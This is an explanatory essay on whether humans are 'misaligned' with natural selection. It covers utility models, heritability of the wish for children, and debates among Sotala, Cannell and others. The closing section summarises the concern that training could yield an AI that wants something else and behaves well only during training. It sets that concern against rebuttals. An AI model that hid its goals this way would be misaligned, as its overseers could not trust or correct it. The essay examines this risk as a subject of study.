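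In the model, an individual's fitness *y* depends on its action *x* and on conditions it cannot fully observe. Selection shapes the individual's utility, which is the quantity it tries to maximise. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain assumptions, the individual will take the best action given both kinds of information if its utility is

*U* = *y* + *α*(*x*, *s*)

Here *s* is what evolutionary history has established, and *α* is an additional reward for the action itself, such as the pleasure of eating. An individual that wanted only offspring would generally make worse choices, because it lacks *s*.

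A made-up example shows how the reward works. Suppose that eating *x* portions of fat adds *vx* − *x*²/2 to fitness, where *v* is the value of fat. The best number of portions is then *v*. Suppose also that *v* is really 6, but a person judging from a short life's experience believes it is 2.

| What the person wants | What the person believes about *v* | Portions eaten | Gain in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
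| Offspring only | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Offspring, plus a pleasure worth 4 per portion | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Offspring, plus the same pleasure | 6 | 10 | 10 |

The pleasure exactly offsets the mistaken belief. It also lets people act on local knowledge, since a person who notices that fat is worth one unit more this winter will eat one more portion. In a later version of the paper, Rayo and Robson reject the common view that people want things in proportion to how much they add to fitness. In the example, the strength of the pleasure depends instead on how far people underestimate the value of fat.

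In the last row, a person learns how fat affects fitness but still takes pleasure in eating it. With two reasons to eat fat, the person eats too much and does no better than someone with neither the knowledge nor the pleasure. A population that came to understand fitness would therefore do badly at first, because it would still have its old appetites. It would do well only if those appetites weakened too, which would harm anyone who lacked the understanding.

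The model is limited as an account of evolution because it contains no genes or generations and assumes that selection has found the best utility function. Its individuals still want offspring because *y* is part of their utility, although Rayo and Robson note that the same utility could be written in terms of actions and conditions alone. The model does more to explain why people want things besides offspring than why many people want offspring so little.

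Robson had earlier argued the opposite side in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*. He considered individuals that choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs they do not know. If their utility comes from their expected rate of producing offspring, they can adapt quickly to any set of payoffs with a simple rule that requires no beliefs about probabilities. A general goal could therefore be valuable in unfamiliar conditions, where old appetites mislead. But a person must wait years to see how many children a choice brings, and decades to see the grandchildren. Like Singh and colleagues' simulated bird, a person with limited information may do badly with the obvious goal.

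The Baldwin effect depends here on whether people with a slightly stronger wish for descendants are fitter than people with a slightly weaker one. Suppose that a stronger wish changes one major choice in each lifetime, such as whom to marry. A better choice raises fitness by 2 per cent and a worse one lowers it by 2 per cent. Worry and lost time lower fitness by 0.3 per cent in either case. If the new choice is better in 60 per cent of cases, the advantage of the stronger wish is 0.02 × (0.6 − 0.4) − 0.003 = 0.001. A gene with this advantage would need about 20,000 generations, or half a million years, to spread through a population of 10,000. If the new choice is better in only 55 per cent of cases, the advantage is −0.001 and the gene tends to disappear.

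### The grandchildren objection

A commenter on the essay about AI training pointed out that early humans could count their grandchildren and compare totals with their neighbours. The number of surviving grandchildren is an excellent proxy for fitness, because it reflects whether children grow up and have children themselves. If people lacked the goal of spreading their genes only because they lacked the concept, they should at least have evolved to plan for as many grandchildren as possible.

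Humans clearly did not evolve the goal of spreading their genes. One commenter slightly prefers the idea of having a couple of grandchildren to having none, but he would like a hundred less than two, partly because he values calm and comfort. His wish to read books affects his daily behaviour far more than any thought of grandchildren. He suspects that a version of himself who cared only about the number of grandchildren would have higher fitness today, and probably would have in the ancestral environment too.

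The essay's author replied that people do have some desire for surviving grandchildren, as selection would predict. He added that if the proxy was available, people must have either not acted on it or acted on it without success. He conceded that this makes his account consistent with the evidence but does not make it better than the alternatives. The objection therefore defeats the claim that the missing concept is a sufficient explanation.

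The commenter offered several explanations of his own, the first being that our ancestors' thinking was limited. Working out that a friendship within the tribe would eventually mean more grandchildren may not have been worth their time, or they may not have been intelligent enough to plan that far ahead. Lack of time is the more convincing reason, since people do plan for decades to gain prestige, and families arrange marriages and inheritances with grandchildren in mind. However, someone seeking prestige sees signs of progress every day, while someone seeking grandchildren may wait 20 years for any result.

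Another explanation, and Yudkowsky's main one, is path dependence, the tendency of evolution to modify what already exists instead of redesigning it. Animals inherited rewards for food and sex for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. When our ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. An engineer might then have replaced all the rewards with one goal and a list of facts, but evolution cannot rebuild a whole system at once.

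A fitness valley separates creatures with many appetites from creatures with one calculated goal, because weakening hunger is dangerous until the calculation is reliable. Path dependence therefore explains well why people are not pure fitness maximisers. It explains less well why people don't have a stronger wish for grandchildren, since that wish could have evolved alongside the old appetites without replacing any.

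The last explanation is that there may be no mutation that makes people care more about the number of their grandchildren and changes little else, because genes affect thoughts only through the growth of a brain and the learning that follows. Turner's inaccessibility argument is similar, but applies to concepts in general. Pointers offer a way round this problem, but a pointer to the number of grandchildren would be difficult to build. Inborn detectors can respond to a grandchild's face, voice and small hands, but a total has no such features, nor does a grandchild who has not been born. This may be why grandparents love the grandchildren they have without feeling a need for many more.

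Selection can favour behaviour that produces more grandchildren without giving anyone the goal of having them. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes argues that women may have evolved to live long past menopause because grandmothers gathered food, which allowed their daughters to wean babies earlier and have the next child sooner. If so, selection strongly favoured this help, but a grandmother needed only to care about the hungry child in front of her.

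The wish for children is most likely weak because it would have added few descendants. In a world without reliable contraception, people who enjoyed sex, loved their babies, and wanted food and respect would already have had most of the grandchildren they could. Selection for the wish would therefore have been weak, as it is on the last undecided genes in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. Modern contraception makes this explanation testable, because the wish now has a much larger effect on how many children people have. If its small effect was the main obstacle, a stronger wish for children should now begin to spread. If genes cannot adjust the wish, selection will act on other traits instead.

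### Contraception as a test

When sex usually led to babies, couples who longed for children and couples who were indifferent might have had equally large families. The sex drive hid differences in the wish for children from selection, much as easy learning hides differences in instinct. With contraception, the wish for children affects family size, so selection can act on those differences.

People had ways to limit their families long before modern contraception. Cannell notes that devices resembling condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal methods. Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI safety, points out that hunter-gatherers have limited their families by infanticide or neglect, so children have long needed parents who wanted to keep them alive. A critic answered that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has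 already been through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. Modern methods have made limiting family size much easier.

For selection to strengthen the wish for children, some of the differences in how strongly people feel it must be heritable. Researchers usually test this by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the variants that differ between people. Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues (2001), in *Behavior genetic modeling of human fertility*, studied Danish twins born between 1953 and 1959. They found a moderate genetic influence on the number of children, equally strong in men and women, and a stronger influence on the age at which people first tried to have a child. The second result bears more directly on motive, because it concerns a decision to try. Behaviour geneticists have also reported heritable differences in the number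 of children people say they want.

Genes may influence family size more when people can choose how many children to have. In *American Fertility Still Runs in Families*, the economist Bryan Caplan reports that upbringing had a moderate effect on family size among Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910. Half a century later, it had no detectable effect on the number of children people had by about 40. *The Biodemography of Fertility* (Mills and Tropf, 2015) reviews research on such differences between generations and on how genes and environments combine. A heritability estimate describes one population at one time, so the Danish results cannot show what would have happened among foragers.

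Family size can be heritable even if the wish for children is not. Briley, Tropf and Mills (2016) examined 2,606 pairs of adult twins because earlier research had not settled why the number of children is heritable. Possible explanations included the age at which people start a family, their education, and their personality. Some heritable influences on family size do not involve wanting children. According to the National Research Council's *Offspring* (2003), antisocial behaviour is associated with larger families and with having children as a teenager. Carelessness with contraception would also raise the number of births, and a twin study could not distinguish genes that affected it from genes for loving babies.

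If the wish itself is heritable, selection could strengthen it quite quickly. Breeders predict the change in a trait over one generation with the equation

*R* = *h*²*S*

Here *h*² is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from the added effects of their genes. *S* is how far the average for parents, counting each parent once per child, exceeds the average for everyone. Suppose people want two children on average, with a standard deviation of one, and also have two on average, and that wanting one more child leads to having half a child more. *S* is then 0.25. If *h*² is 0.2, the average number wanted rises by 0.05 per generation, so it would rise by one child in 20 generations, or about 500 years. This is much faster than the spread of a new mutation because the helpful variants are already common.

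These figures are invented, and the twin studies do not measure whether such a change is under way. The calculation also assumes that society stays the same for 500 years. Birth rates have fallen across much of the world within a few generations, far too quickly for genetic change to explain, and another social change could easily outweigh a genetic trend. One commenter on Cannell's essay predicted that groups with small families would shrink while groups such as the Amish grew. Another replied that such groups differ mostly in culture, and that large families become less common as a group comes into contact with the wider world.

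Even if such a prediction came true, it would be about a simpler goal than inclusive fitness. A wish for three or four children is only a proxy for fitness, because it doesn't extend to nephews and nieces, and adopting a baby may satisfy it. The evidence makes it plausible that genes can strengthen the desire to raise children, but it doesn't suggest that they can produce a desire to spread genes.

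### Are humans misaligned with evolution?

AI safety researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its designers intended, and some describe humans as misaligned with evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this description in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that many people value children but point out that almost nobody tries to have as many as possible. People compete much harder for promotions and university places than for chances to donate sperm or eggs. Sperm and egg banks have to pay donors, whereas people who wanted above all to spread their genes would pay to donate. Even among tyrants, most did not try to have thousands of children.

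In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala objects to this description, arguing that evolution never optimised humans for fitness as such. It favoured particular traits, and the traits it favoured kept changing. For example, when soot blackened English cities, dark moths became more common than light ones because birds could see them less easily. When the air became cleaner, the light moths returned.

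He compares this to breeding pale moths. Suppose a breeder has 100 moths, and 60 per cent of the copies of a gene are the variant for paleness. The breeder picks the moths that look pale enough, and the pale variant's share rises to 67.5 per cent in the next generation. The pale variant has higher fitness than the dark one (45 new copies for each old one, against 32.5), but the breeder was choosing pale moths and never thought about fitness. The fitness calculation measures how strongly the breeder favoured pale moths.

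In the same way, Sotala argues, selection favoured ancestors who wanted sex, children and many other things, and people today still want them. One critic replied that a man could have hundreds of children through sperm banks with very little effort, yet almost no man tries. Sotala answered that there were no sperm banks in the ancestral environment, so selection could not have favoured using them.

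Sotala's account fits the Baldwin effect well, because high fitness does not by itself push a mind towards wanting fitness. But the contrast that interests Yudkowsky and Soares remains. The traits that spread were those that increased the frequency of their genes, and the resulting minds do not care about that frequency.

Cannell goes further and calls human evolution a success for alignment. He estimates that there are more than 10,000 times as many copies of human genes as of a typical great ape species' genes. He argues that if intelligence tended to turn animals against reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that stopped breeding, and nobody has found any. He adds that some people consciously try to have as many descendants as they can. Their genes would become more common if the other drives began to fail.

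The commenter TekhneMakre replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. For example, a gene that gives its carriers 5 per cent more offspring than other members of the species will spread to everyone, even if the population is a fifth smaller once everyone has it. Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans have succeeded by any reasonable measure. TekhneMakre thinks most of the selection that shaped humans took place within the species, which is the usual view among biologists.

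Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in a published dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. Cannell said that many individuals in any species fail to reproduce, and that it makes no difference to evolution whether they died young or chose not to have children. TekhneMakre replied that the reason matters when asking what people are trying to do. Many people could easily have more children and know it, and some, including TekhneMakre, find the idea of a world full of their own copies revolting.

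Cannell gave the example of men who go to great lengths to donate sperm, in some cases committing serious crimes. He also argued that a brain running on 20 watts could never calculate its fitness directly, so a complicated set of proxies is the best design available. TekhneMakre accepted that a few such donors count, but attributed the size of the human population to technology, which is useful for almost any purpose. On this view, people may in future use their power to reduce the number of copies of their genes. Cannell rejected such predictions as evidence because they assume the failure they are supposed to prove.

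TekhneMakre changed position on one point, accepting that evolution has no plans or preferences about the distant future. TekhneMakre therefore proposed calling humans "selection-misaligned", meaning that a process selected them for one thing and they pursue another, rather than "values-misaligned", which would require a creator with goals of its own. This wording removes much of the disagreement. Cannell is right that human drives have so far produced an extraordinary number of humans, but a goal is something in an individual's mind, and population size is very weak evidence of what people want.

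### What the authors infer about AI

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution as a warning about AI. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson's (2025) review of their book, summarises the argument as follows. Knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in other conditions. Nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. Similarly, developers who reward an AI for good behaviour may produce one that wants something else and behaves well only during training.

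Training differs from evolution mainly in that it changes an AI's weights, the connection strengths that store its learned concepts, whereas genes must act through the development of a brain that has not yet learned anything. The essay that set out the four conditions argues that a language model already has some concept of kindness, so training could strengthen the processes that use it. Evolution had no such concept of fitness to work with. A reader of the 2025 book made the same point, and another replied that knowing about fitness does not stop people from wanting ice cream. The grandchildren objection is a better reply, because a mind can have a suitable concept without selection making it the main goal. Training has a more direct route to the concept than genes do, but it may still reinforce a proxy, such as producing answers that people rate as kind.

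Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training altogether. Selection changes genes once per generation. In that time a brain makes more than a billion small changes through learning, none of which selection corrects. Developers do not train AI like this. Pope also argues that ancestral and modern humans are like two systems trained separately on different experiences, so the contrast between them does not show how one trained system behaves when conditions change. These arguments are a strong reason not to estimate the risk from AI by analogy with evolution, but they are less convincing about contraception, since many people who grew up before the pill started using it as adults. Sotala is more hopeful, arguing that people have largely kept the changing mixture of desires that evolution favoured, so an AI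 trained consistently towards one goal might keep it even more reliably.
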